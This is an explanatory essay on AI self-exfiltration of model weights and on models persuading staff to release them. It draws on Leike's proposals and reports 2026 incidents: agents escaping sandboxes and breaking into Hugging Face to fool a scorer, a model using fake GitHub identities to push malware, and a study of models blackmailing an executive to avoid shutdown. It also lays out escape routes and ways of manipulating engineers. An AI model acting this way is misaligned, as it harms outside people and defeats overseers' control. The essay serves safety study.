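# Self-exfiltration and persuading staff to release model weights: abilities to keep out of AI models used for alignment research

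## The plan to automate alignment research, and the two abilities it should avoid

An AI model self-exfiltrates when it causes a copy of itself to reach a computer that its developer does not control. It might break through the developer's security and copy itself out, or persuade a staff member to send out a copy. Both possibilities became concerns for a research plan in July 2023, when OpenAI announced that it would build an AI model to do alignment research, which studies how to make models pursue what their developers intend and how to check that they do. Jan Leike, who co-led the project, wanted a model that would be very useful for this research but not too good at self-exfiltration.

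### Weights, agents and the machines they run on

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, the developer's computers run the model on enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjust the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Later rounds of training shape how it answers people and carries out tasks. To run the finished model, a computer turns input text into numbers, combines them with the weights in a long series of calculations, and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. Whatever the model has learned is in the weights, so anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run it, whether or not the developer agrees, and beyond the reach of the developer's monitoring and off switches. The file is large (a trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte), but it can be copied like any other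 file, leaving the original in place.

A model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent through a harness, software that lets it use tools and see the results. The harness sends the model a task and a description of the tools. The model writes a command, for example to run a program. The harness runs the command on a computer and adds the output to the text the model reads next, and the model then writes another command. After hundreds or thousands of rounds, an agent may have written a piece of software or finished an experiment with very little human help.

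In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *Automated Alignment Researchers* that it had set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on an alignment problem. Each copy had access to a sandbox (a restricted computer environment), a forum for sharing findings with the other eight, storage for code, and a remote server that scored its ideas.

An agent's weights are usually stored on inference servers, which use them to compute the model's output. The harness typically runs on another computer, and the sandbox, where the agent's commands run, on a third. In ordinary operation only the model's text passes between these machines, so an agent that lists every file in its sandbox will not find its own weights there. An agent that escapes from the sandbox onto the internet may do real damage without having taken its weights. To take them, it would have to break into the inference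 servers, which developers guard more closely, partly by capping how much data can leave. Outsiders can seldom tell how well a given company separates these machines. Some engineers also need access to the weights to do their jobs, so an agent could always try to get the weights through them.

A model's capability is what it can do if it tries, and its propensity is how likely it is to try. One model may be able to break into a server but show no tendency to do it, while another tries at every chance and fails. Testers assess capability by asking the model to do its best at the task. Propensity is harder to establish, because a model that behaves well under observation may behave differently when it is not observed.

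### OpenAI's automated researcher

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team with four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. For this work, OpenAI set aside 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with Leike, the head of alignment.

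The plan started from a weakness in the usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and training moves the model toward the ones they prefer, which works only if people can tell which answer is better. In an interview with Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast that summer, Leike said he did not expect the method to scale to models whose work people no longer understand. A future model might plant a flaw that no reviewer would spot in a large body of code. The reviewers would then reward the flaw along with the rest of the code.

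OpenAI planned to start with a system less capable than superintelligence, a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", and run very large numbers of copies to work on aligning its successors. People would still have to align this first model. To do so, the company planned to use other AI systems to help judge the model's output during training, and to search its behavior and internals for problems. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether those searches detected them.

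In an interview later that month, which Filan published as the AI X-risk Research Podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike explained how the work would pass from people to AI. He pictured AI taking over one type of task after another across the whole team, rather than replacing employees one by one. People would move to whatever work remained, until AI did 99% or 99.9% of all tasks. The last percent matters a lot because the remaining human work sets the pace. If tasks take similar effort and people still do one in a hundred, a team of fixed size can do about a hundred times as much research as before; if they do one in a thousand, it can do about a thousand times as much.

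Some of these tasks are ordinary machine learning engineering, such as coding and running an experiment, and Leike expected the field to automate those anyway. His own team would concentrate on the other tasks, such as deciding which experiments could improve human oversight of AI or what to do next after finishing a paper. He thought help with these questions would be very valuable because experts disagreed about them.

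### The two abilities

Filan asked whether it would be a problem if the model were far better than people at some of these tasks. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, already knew more facts than any person. Leike answered that wide knowledge "isn't particularly scary". He wanted to establish how risky it would be to use the system for alignment research at all. Once AI does nearly all of the research, people can no longer look at everything it does, and the model might lie to them or use the opportunity to take over.

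He then discussed the skills a model would need for this. He called one of them, self-exfiltration, "really key", and soon wrote a separate essay about it. In the interview he described two forms. In the first, the model is good at "breaking the security precautions and accessing its own weights" and tries to copy them to somewhere else on the internet. In the second, it is good at persuading an engineer who has access to the weights to download a copy and send it out. The first form requires the model to get past the technical barriers between the agent and the inference servers. The company already lets the engineer through those barriers, so a model that is poor at hacking could in principle still get its weights out by persuasion.

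Leike said that developers can measure how good a model is at both abilities and compare the result with how much the model helps with alignment research. Filan asked whether the idea was that the models should not be too good at "these scary tasks", and Leike agreed, though he named no passing score in that exchange. Under this proposal, a company looks for a model that does well on research and badly on both forms of self-exfiltration, so a high research score alone is not enough to show that a model is fit for the job. Filan objected that the skills of a good alignment researcher may themselves be the dangerous ones, and Leike replied that the order in which models acquire skills is an empirical question.

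Leike told Wiblin that his team's central difficulty was distinguishing a system that truly tries to help with alignment research from one that pretends to while intending to self-exfiltrate or seize power. He said the two look exactly the same while people are looking. The second system could start by presenting its research results in a way that led people who applied them to give it, or a related system, more room to act later. To catch it, Leike wanted checks that were not used in training, since a model trained on a test learns to pass it. Such checks were at an early stage in 2023, and he said that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, had produced no "slam dunk results on language models". The proposal concerns capability, which is easier to test. If a model does its best in the test, developers can learn whether it can reach its weights without first determining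 its goals.

Leike lists lying separately from self-exfiltration. He first asked whether the model was "spinning really coherent lies", and later in the interview he named systematic deception and self-exfiltration as the two threats from misaligned models that deserved particular worry. He is less concerned about a model that lies only occasionally and admits it when asked than about one that lies so consistently that questioning it never reveals a contradiction. The two threats overlap when a model deceives an engineer into sending out the weights, but either can occur alone. A model could falsify research for years without copying any files, or break into a server without communicating with anyone.

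Leike also proposed to study consistent lying and self-exfiltration differently. To find out how close existing models were to lying consistently, he was willing to train one to do it and see how much help it needed. He would give it a harmless secret goal, such as getting a person to say a certain catchphrase or running a command that does nothing. He compared this to hiring someone to test a building's security, whose only task is to get inside and shake hands. He would not train a model to self-exfiltrate, because it might become good at it. Developers should therefore measure that ability without teaching it, which limits how hard they can push a model to show what it can do.

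A company that insists on a model that is good at alignment research but poor at escape may have to accept a weaker model. Researchers call such a loss of performance an alignment tax. Leike argued that this tax matters less for an automated alignment researcher than for a commercial chatbot, though he was discussing the choice to train a model on small, separately checked tasks when training it on whole projects might make it more capable. A chatbot with a high alignment tax loses customers to its rivals. Leike said an automated alignment researcher has no customers and only has to be useful to the company that built it, where the alternative is to hire more people, which is slow. The same argument applies to limiting escape skills if the tax is moderate, but not if a model poor at escape is also too poor at research to replace much human work.

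### From plan to practice

When Leike gave these interviews, there was no automated researcher to test. His team had repeatedly tried using GPT-4 to help with alignment research and found it "just not very useful". The team planned to have a good idea of the necessary alignment techniques after two years and a mostly finished automated researcher after three, in mid-2026.

OpenAI's team did not last that long. Leike resigned in May 2024, and CBS News' *OpenAI leader Jan Leike resigns* quotes him as saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The online outlet Data Phoenix reported that he joined Anthropic to lead a team that studies automated alignment research, among other subjects. It described the old Superalignment team as apparently "slowly disbanded".

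Leike kept pursuing the idea after he left. With Wen, Qiu and two others, he co-wrote *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full report on the nine Claude agents. The agents worked on how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one, which stands in for people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. On the study's scale, 0 means the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 means it performs as well as it possibly could. Two human researchers spent seven days refining known methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

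That result is striking, but the problem suited the agents unusually well because a single number measured success. Most alignment problems have no such measure. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-scale commercial model, it found no statistically significant improvement. Some agents also gamed the scoring. One noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the strong model always choose that answer.

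Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company does not yet have a plan for the larger goal of aligning superintelligence (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Leike's four years run out about ten months after that statement.

AI models now do a substantial share of the research at the leading companies, so Leike's comparison concerns models in daily use. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor in mid-August 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work that month, up from under 1% in February. Claude models did the rating for this estimate.

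## What counts as self-exfiltration

*Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability* (Leike, 2023) defines self-exfiltration as a model stealing its own weights by copying them to a server its owner does not control. Leike argued that testers worried about misalignment, where a model might pursue aims its developer never intended, should first ask whether the model can do this.

### What it means to control a model

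Under Leike's test, an owner controls a model if they can shut it off, limit who can use it, move it to another machine, and erase it. For the near future, he suggested a shortcut: asking whether the model is running on the owner's own servers. The shortcut needs some care because AI companies rent many of their computers from cloud providers. A company that can switch off a rented machine and wipe its disks passes the full test, even though another company owns the hardware.

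Legally owning a model does not give the developer control over a copy running on a stranger's server. The developer can ask the server's operator to shut it down, but the operator may not answer or may refuse. Leike thought the developer would then find it very hard, perhaps impossible, to stop the model quickly.

A model can do harm while its owner controls it, through accident, misuse or misalignment, but the owner can stop it after noticing, which limits further harm. Leike thought that a developer who lost this control would probably never regain it. Copies and backups are very easy to make, and it is very hard to find them all. Even if the police seized a server holding stolen weights, the developer could not tell whether the model, or someone who found the file, had already made another copy.

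Leike thought an escaped model would most likely fall behind newer models rather than become steadily more powerful, because competing with the leading developers would take a huge number of specialized chips and world-class skill in machine learning. It might run a business, possibly a criminal one, to pay for its computing, and other criminals might steal it. He wrote that this could do a lot of harm, though it would not necessarily be a catastrophe. His point about skill has weakened since 2023, because models now do a substantial share of the research at the leading companies, but an escaped model would still be short of chips.

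Whether a model can self-exfiltrate depends on the company as well as the model. Leike noted that escape may be easier when more employees can handle the weights, so the same model might escape from one company but not from another. He also listed dangerous skills that have little bearing on escape but affect how much damage an escaped model could do. One was skill in training new models. He argued that a model doesn't need this skill to run elsewhere, because it only has to install and debug existing software. If he was right, a model could be an expert machine learning researcher and still be unable to get its weights out.

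### Six similar events

Six other events resemble self-exfiltration, and several of them can happen together. They differ in how much control the developer keeps.

| Event | Do the weights leave? | Can the developer still stop the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox escape | Usually not | Yes, unless the weights left too |
| Breaking into other people's systems | No | Yes, but programs left behind may keep running |
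| Theft of weights by outsiders | Yes | No |
| Self-replication | Only if the new copy is on an outside machine | Only if the new copy is on the developer's machines |
| Rogue internal deployment | No | Yes, once staff discover it |
| Escape with the harness alone | No | Yes, by cutting off its access |

An agent that escapes its sandbox has reached a computer or network that its developer meant to keep it away from. The model behind the agent normally still runs on the developer's inference servers, so stopping those servers stops the agent, even if it has reached other machines.

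This is also true of an agent that breaks into another organization's computers. But the agent may have planted programs there that keep running after the developer turns the model off, and the victim has to find and remove them.

When a rival company or a foreign government steals the weights, the developer loses control just as completely as it does in self-exfiltration. Leike distinguished the two because the attacker is different, and he pointed out that the world had never seen a digital system that hacks itself. Unlike outside thieves, who have to find a way into the company, a model already runs on the company's machines, and employees work with it every day.

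Self-replication means that a model sets up a working copy of itself on another machine. A model can self-exfiltrate without replicating, because its weights are beyond the developer's control once they are on an outside server, even if they sit unused. A model that starts a second copy on another of the developer's machines has replicated but not self-exfiltrated, because the developer can still turn off both. Leike expected replication to be easier, since far more people could do it than could steal a model from an AI company. Experiments on replication may therefore leave out the hardest part of an escape. A contributor to the LessWrong page *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* objected that the replication described there amounted to copying a working installation into another folder on the same computer.

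In a rogue internal deployment, AI agents run on the developer's own computers without human knowledge or permission. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* introduced the broader term "rogue deployment" and proposed sorting possible AI catastrophes by whether they involve one. Staff can shut down such agents while they remain inside the company, but must first discover them. METR, an organization that measures what AI models can do, had a tester spend three weeks at Anthropic working out how a hostile Claude might start a rogue internal deployment without being caught (Wiblin, 2026).

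An agent that moves only its harness to an outside computer has not self-exfiltrated, because the weights have not moved and the developer can still do everything on Leike's list. The harness is a small program and much easier to move than the weights. It would send requests to the developer's inference servers much as a customer's software does, but with a stolen access key. The developer could stop this by canceling the key. If the agent had many keys, or was paying for access with stolen money, the developer might have to shut the model down for everyone, which would be expensive if millions of people were using it.

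### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 agents at OpenAI got out of their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, this grew out of a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must use a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. OpenAI was running the test on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and on a research model it did not intend to release. To measure the models' full ability, it had turned off the filters that normally block hacking. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, and OpenAI meant each agent to work alone.

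OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some were probably impossible, but the agents rarely gave up. All the agents could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and some found ways to use it to leave messages for each other and to get onto the internet. There they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. Between July 11 and July 13, they used these credentials and flaws they discovered in Hugging Face's software to run commands on dozens of its servers and download private data and code.

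OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research study the agents' behavior on its premises for six days. They received records of about 1,300 agents' reasoning and actions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The research model accounted for around 95% of the agents involved.

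None of the agents' aims required them to take their own weights. They wanted a passing score. Within hours of finding each other, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it, but they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the flag. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how flags were obtained, so the agents could have passed by submitting theirs. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation for Redwood, adds that some agents joined to find solutions to their own tasks, or to obtain credentials and computers that the group could share.

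OpenAI traced part of the behavior to training. In some training tasks the intended tools were missing or broken, and agents had succeeded by tampering with the systems around them. Training rewarded this, which made them more likely to do it again. Agents with more time to reason were also more likely to join the message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also quotes agents that refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical".

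OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. In late May, an internal team had noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. On June 27, a security alert led staff to agents that were using the package service in this way, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On July 4, the agents' traffic knocked out the package service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and resumed the tests on July 7. Agents were back on the internet the next day. When Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until July 20, a week after the attack ended. The company says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

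The incident was clearly a sandbox escape and a break-in. On Leike's test it does not look like self-exfiltration, because OpenAI could still do everything on his list. It had shut down the research model's known workloads by July 23, and it found and stopped one more version from the same family on July 29. According to an update to its first announcement (OpenAI, 2026), it also encrypted the research model and restricted access to it. It then isolated the weights in restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations. These steps show that OpenAI controlled the copies it knew about, but they don't rule out another copy running on a computer it didn't know about.

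### Whether any weights left

The agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems. By July 19 some of them, including agents running on another unreleased model, had gained administrator control of a research cluster that supported the sandboxes and had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not state in its technical report whether any of these secrets could have given access to stored model weights, or whether the agents reached any weights. It reports only how it locked down the research model's weights afterward. OpenAI also promised tighter control of access to weights in its summary of the incident. A careful company would take both steps after such a break-in, even if nobody had touched the weights.

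METR and Redwood could not settle the question either. Their agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behavior up to July 13 and left out the extent of the security breach, so they did not study the following week, when agents got deepest into OpenAI's own systems. They also had far too much material for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. That model had taken part in the attack, and they wrote that they could not rule out that it had misled them.

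Within days of its first announcement, OpenAI came under pressure to publish more (Fortune, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). Hugging Face CEO Clement Delangue asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others in the industry to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI promised a technical report and published it on August 26. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that the report still lacked the exact instructions OpenAI's researchers had given the agents.

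Some critics demanded only that OpenAI show that no copy of the model had got away, and that companies do the same after every sandbox escape. They argued that because OpenAI had overlooked its agents' activity for days, its failure to notice a theft of weights would be poor evidence that there had been none, though they did not claim that a copy had probably left. They also argued that companies in other industries where an accident could be disastrous have to produce evidence of safety, not just a confident guess.

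Others replied that nothing suggested the agents had come near the weights. The weights are normally on separate, better-guarded machines. An agent that moved through its own developer's network toward them would probably set off more alarms than one that attacked an outside company. On this view, the attack on Hugging Face hardly changes the odds that OpenAI has lost any weights.

The odds do seem low. The agents were trying to pass a test, and their weights would not have helped. The size of the weights would also make them harder to steal. The largest stolen file for which OpenAI gives a figure was 731 megabytes, and a trillion-weight model stored in a one-terabyte file would be more than a thousand times as large. The argument about alarms is weaker. Agents did set off alarms inside OpenAI in June and early July, but the staff who responded did not understand what they were seeing. Later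 in July, agents took over a research cluster and read its secrets before anyone stopped them.

OpenAI cannot prove that no copy of the weights exists, but it could publish which accounts opened the weight files during those weeks and how much data left the machines that store them, and let an outside investigator check the records. The records would have to come from systems that the agents could not alter. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its monitors read. METR, however, found faked command output in at least 96 of the transcripts that OpenAI gave it, though all the fakes it found were small, obvious tests. The critics' demand is reasonable if this kind of check would satisfy it, because the burden on OpenAI would be small compared with the harm from a copy that it could never recall.

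### Public weights and human instructions

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Leike regarded such models as "already exfiltrated", because the developer gives up control of them on release. If an agent built on one of these models copies the weights to another server, the developer loses no further control, and the agent doesn't have to break through any security. The agent may still have replicated itself, though, and whoever was running it may be unable to stop the new copy. The important questions about these models are how well they can keep themselves running and what harm they can do. But if a company trains a public model further in private, it controls the new weights, so the definition applies to them.

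Leike also counted it as self-exfiltration when a person, inside or outside the company, orders a model to copy itself out. The definition doesn't depend on the model's motives, and the loss of control is the same whatever they are, but different motives call for different remedies. Training a model not to want to leave gives little protection if it will still copy itself out for a thief who asks. The developer also has to make the model refuse such orders or make sure that it can't carry them out.

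Self-exfiltration is harder to tell from ordinary theft when a person and a model share the work. If an engineer decides to sell the weights and asks the model how to compress the files, that is ordinary theft with some technical help. It is self-exfiltration if the model persuaded the engineer to send the weights out, even if the model never touched the files, because the engineer carried out the model's plan. A workable rule is to count any case where the model planned the unauthorized copying or carried it out.

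An agent that moves weights to a new data center on its company's orders has not self-exfiltrated, as long as the company can shut down the copy there. But if the agent mistypes the destination and sends the weights to a stranger's server, the company has lost control of a copy. Leike's word "steal" suggests intent, which would exclude this accident, but the accident counts under his test of control. That test is the better guide here because the company cannot recall the copy, whether the model stole it or sent it by mistake.

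## Persuading staff to release the weights

Leike's 2023 essay lists three ways a model might get its weights out. It could persuade an employee to send them, trick an employee into sending them, or exploit a flaw in the company's software. A persuaded engineer knows that the weights are leaving and has decided to let them go, whereas a tricked engineer believes they are doing something harmless, such as approving a routine change to a storage system.

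A model needs a very strong case to persuade an engineer to release its weights, because the engineer would knowingly risk their career and perhaps prosecution. Tricking an engineer may take only a plausible story and a moment of inattention, since the engineer doesn't see the risk. A model might also combine routes by tricking someone into revealing a password, then using it to exploit a software flaw that it could not otherwise have reached.

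### Five kinds of influence

Leike pointed out that persuasion doesn't have to involve lying. An engineer might send out the weights after hearing only true statements. Honest argument is one of at least five ways a model could influence the people around it.

| Kind of influence | What the model does | Example in an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Honest argument | Gives reasons that it believes and would state openly | It argues that outside researchers would find safety flaws the company has missed, and that they need the weights to do so |
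| Manipulation | Plays on emotions or weaknesses so that the person stops weighing reasons | After weeks of friendly late-night conversation, it tells a lonely engineer that nobody else can save it from deletion |
| Deception | Creates a false belief | It forges a manager's request to copy the weights to a "backup" server that belongs to a stranger |
| Coercion | Threatens harm | It threatens to reveal an engineer's affair unless a copy goes out by midnight |
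| Payment | Offers something of value | It offers an engineer with debts a share of money it has earned or stolen online |

Each kind depends on different resources. Honest argument requires only a conversation. Coercion requires damaging information, which an agent with access to a company's email may well have. Payment requires money. That is a real obstacle for most agents, although the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) mentions a Claude model that tried to access money without permission after getting onto the internet during a test.

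A developer that trained its model never to lie would therefore block deception but leave the other four open. It could also train the model to refuse to make threats or offer bribes. Honest argument is much harder to forbid, because a research model is supposed to tell people when their plans are mistaken and explain what they should do instead.

Argument is also hard to distinguish from manipulation in practice. Suppose a model tells an engineer that it does not want to be deleted, and the engineer believes that AI systems may deserve moral consideration. The model has given a true and relevant reason if it really has that wish, but it is manipulating the engineer if it says so because it has learned that people respond to such statements. The words are the same in both cases, and the engineer has no reliable way to tell which it is.

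### One engineer or the whole company

A model needs to persuade only one engineer with the right access, and the two of them can then act within hours. But they have to act secretly because the company will try to stop them, and colleagues may notice a very large transfer of data.

The model could instead try to convince the company's leaders to publish the weights. This would take much longer and involve many more people, some of whom would object. But if it worked, no alarm would go off, because the company itself would be releasing the files. An official release isn't unauthorized copying, so it isn't usually called self-exfiltration, but the loss of control is the same.

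A model trying to persuade staff to release weights could use arguments that respectable people already make. In July 2026 more than 50 companies signed an open letter arguing that public weights give businesses better access to AI, support economic growth and promote competition. The Center for AI Safety notes that the signatories did not want every model to be public and favored reserving the most capable ones for the hardest problems. Publishing a developer's strongest research system would therefore go well beyond what the signatories supported, but a model could use most of their reasoning to argue for it.

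Executives who heard this argument from a model could not dismiss it as obviously hostile. They would have to judge it on its merits, using evidence from other sources, because the model could also sway their decision by slanting the safety results it reported.

*Powerful AIs might escape containment by releasing themselves as open-weight models* (Goedecke, 2026) describes a plan in which a model bypasses its own company and gets outsiders to run it. The model obtains its weights, perhaps by hacking, then uploads them under the name of an invented AI company and announces a new open-weight model. Hosting companies compete to offer strong open-weight models, so they would quickly host copies, and customers would pay to use them.

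Goedecke guesses that a model like Claude Mythos needs twenty or thirty of Nvidia's B300 chips to run. If it used them secretly, their owner would soon notice that such expensive machines were busy. The plan avoids this problem by having the model pose as a legitimate product, so that people host it willingly. Goedecke expects the original developer to recognize its model before long but to be unable to stop it, because someone abroad would host the weights even if American law forbade it.

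He concedes that taking the weights is probably the hardest part, and the essay gives no reason to think models can do it. But the essay does make a single leak look more dangerous, because an engineer who agreed to help would only have to post the files once, without finding or paying for any chips.

### The AI-box games

People worried about this kind of persuasion long before language models existed. They asked whether an AI on a computer with no network connection could talk its keeper into connecting it. Many were confident that they would refuse. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, offered to test this by playing the AI himself.

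The two players talked by text for at least two hours. The person playing the gatekeeper had to keep taking part but could refuse to release the AI for any reason or none, even by stepping out of character. Yudkowsky could not offer real money or any other real-world benefit. The players agreed to keep the conversation secret and to announce only whether the gatekeeper had let the AI out.

Both gatekeepers in 2002 let Yudkowsky out, although each had said beforehand that no AI could persuade them. He later wrote that he had played three more games against people who offered to stake thousands of dollars. He won one and lost two, for a total of three wins in five games, and said he stopped because he disliked what losing brought out in him.

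The games show that text alone can change the mind of someone who expected to hold firm, but they show little else. Five games are too few to estimate a rate, and the players were volunteers who had sought out the challenge. Since the conversations are secret, nobody can tell whether the gatekeepers gave in to an argument that would work on an engineer or to one that only made sense inside the game. Engineers also have more to lose, since sending out real weights could end their careers, while the gatekeepers who gave in only lost a bet. The persuader was a person, so the results don't directly show what any model can do.

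Goedecke, who once built a website where strangers played the two roles against each other, thinks the question is now partly moot. In his view, today's models are not yet overwhelmingly persuasive, but people give them internet access and money without being asked. An agent that already has broad permissions inside a company may need to persuade someone to grant only one more.

### The fake identities on GitHub

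In July 2026 an Anthropic model tried to deceive real people into accepting malicious code. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had set agents a hacking challenge in which they had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a small practice network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and turned off the filters that normally block hacking. According to its *Incident Report*, published that August, AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of that model's 43 runs.

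In *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, Constantin (2026) explains that the most serious case began with instructions that mistakenly ruled out the intended route. This made the challenge extremely difficult and perhaps impossible within the rules. After its permitted attempts failed, Mythos 5 noticed that a machine in the practice network was contacting GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It searched there for a project that it thought the machine downloaded, and submitted a change containing hidden malware to the project's developers, who had no connection with the test.

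A change to a GitHub project takes effect only after one of the people who run the project, called maintainers, approves it. Mythos 5 researched the maintainers and created several fake identities to pressure them. It endorsed its own change from these accounts and, as The Record reported, emailed the developers under invented names. When a GitHub user publicly identified malware in the change, the agent rewrote its code's history to remove the evidence and claimed that the malicious part had been included by accident. It then timed more fake endorsements so that they would look independent.

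None of this worked. A maintainer refused the change, and a member of the public who distrusted the code opened it only in an isolated environment built for handling suspicious code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but warned that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented success, with no technical barrier as a backup. Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment".

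Mythos 5 was trying to finish a hacking challenge and made no attempt to take its weights. The case is still relevant to whether models might trick employees, because AI companies also rely on people to approve changes that agents have written. It is weak evidence of skill, since it was a single campaign and the targets saw through it. It is much better evidence of propensity, because nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. In some other runs, agents also went beyond the rules even though they had the instructions needed to solve the challenge properly.

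One possible excuse is that Mythos 5 thought the maintainers were not real. It called them "personas" and repeatedly wrote that they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took the agent's record of its work up to just before it submitted the malicious code, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the agent continue, while another program simulated the internet's responses so that nobody could be harmed.

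With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in each of 25 trials. When the researchers also inserted a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25. But when they stopped it and asked directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. A company that asks its research model whether it would deceive the staff may therefore get an honest-sounding answer that doesn't predict what the model will do during a difficult task.

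Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges that resembled the original. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models tried this in 1% of runs or fewer. Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of its runs, but often ran out of working memory before it could go further.

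Another AI model played the outsiders in these simulations, so the rates measure how often a model tries to deceive people, not how often people would believe it. The low rates of the newest Claude models are not entirely reassuring, because those models more often suspected that someone was testing their alignment and may have behaved better for that reason. GPT-6 Astra's high rate is hard to interpret because the model stated in 89% of runs that the results from its tools were fabricated.

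When Mythos 5 stopped short of an attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an email or GitHub account. An agent inside an AI company would not face that obstacle, because staff already know it and talk with it. But inventing a colleague is harder in a company with a staff directory than on a public website.

### The blackmail study

A year before the GitHub incident, Anthropic studied coercion in a simulation. It placed 16 models from several developers in the role of Alex, an agent that reads a fictional company's email and can send messages without approval. The emails showed that an executive named Kyle planned to shut the model down that afternoon and replace it, and that he was having an affair. In the main version, Anthropic also gave the model the goal of serving American interests, which the fictional company's new leaders were abandoning.

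Anthropic wrote the emails to make blackmail look like the only option that could work. For instance, Kyle's colleagues had already tried to change his mind, and the chief executive could not be reached. The researchers ran each model 100 times. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, DeepSeek-R1 in 79%, GPT-4o in 15%, and Qwen3-235B in 9%. Llama 4 Maverick never blackmailed him with the standard text, but did so in 12% of runs after a small addition to it.

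The results depended heavily on the scenario. When the replacement had the same goals and the model had no assigned goal of its own, Opus 4 still used blackmail in 86% of runs, but GPT-4.1's rate fell to zero. With neither a threat nor a conflict of goals, no model blackmailed anyone. An instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage cut Opus 4's rate from 96% to 37%.

In a second scenario, someone claiming to represent a rival company messaged the agent to ask for confidential military blueprints. All 16 models sent them in at least some runs when their assigned goal matched the supposed rival's, although they had no proof that the message was genuine. This time the agent's own company had promised not to shut the model down, so self-preservation could not explain the leaks.

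Anthropic acknowledged that real agents usually have more choices than blackmail or failure, and that the emails put all the useful facts close together, which may have led the models to use them. The researchers had also revised the scenario repeatedly to draw out bad behavior from two Claude models. At the time, they knew of no such behavior in ordinary use.

The models may also have treated the scenario as fiction. Anthropic told Opus 4 to first work out whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it said it was a test. The difference suggests that artificial scenarios could understate the problem, but a model's stated reasoning does not reliably reflect what drives its behavior.

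Anthropic measured how often models send a blackmail threat, but could not measure how often a threat works, because Kyle, the target, was fictional. This is the largest gap in the evidence on whether blackmail could get weights released. Blackmail is also a poor way for a model to get its weights out, because it reveals to the victim that the model is hostile. An engineer who shows the message to a manager can have the model shut down the same day.

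### How researchers measure persuasion

The largest trials measure how far a conversation with a chatbot moves a stranger's political opinions. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructing it to use a good technique made it up to 27% more persuasive. The most persuasive combination moved opinions by about 16 points on average.

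Packing the conversation with factual claims worked best, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. This suggests that a model trained only to persuade people will drift toward making false claims, though it doesn't contradict Leike's point that a model can persuade without lying.

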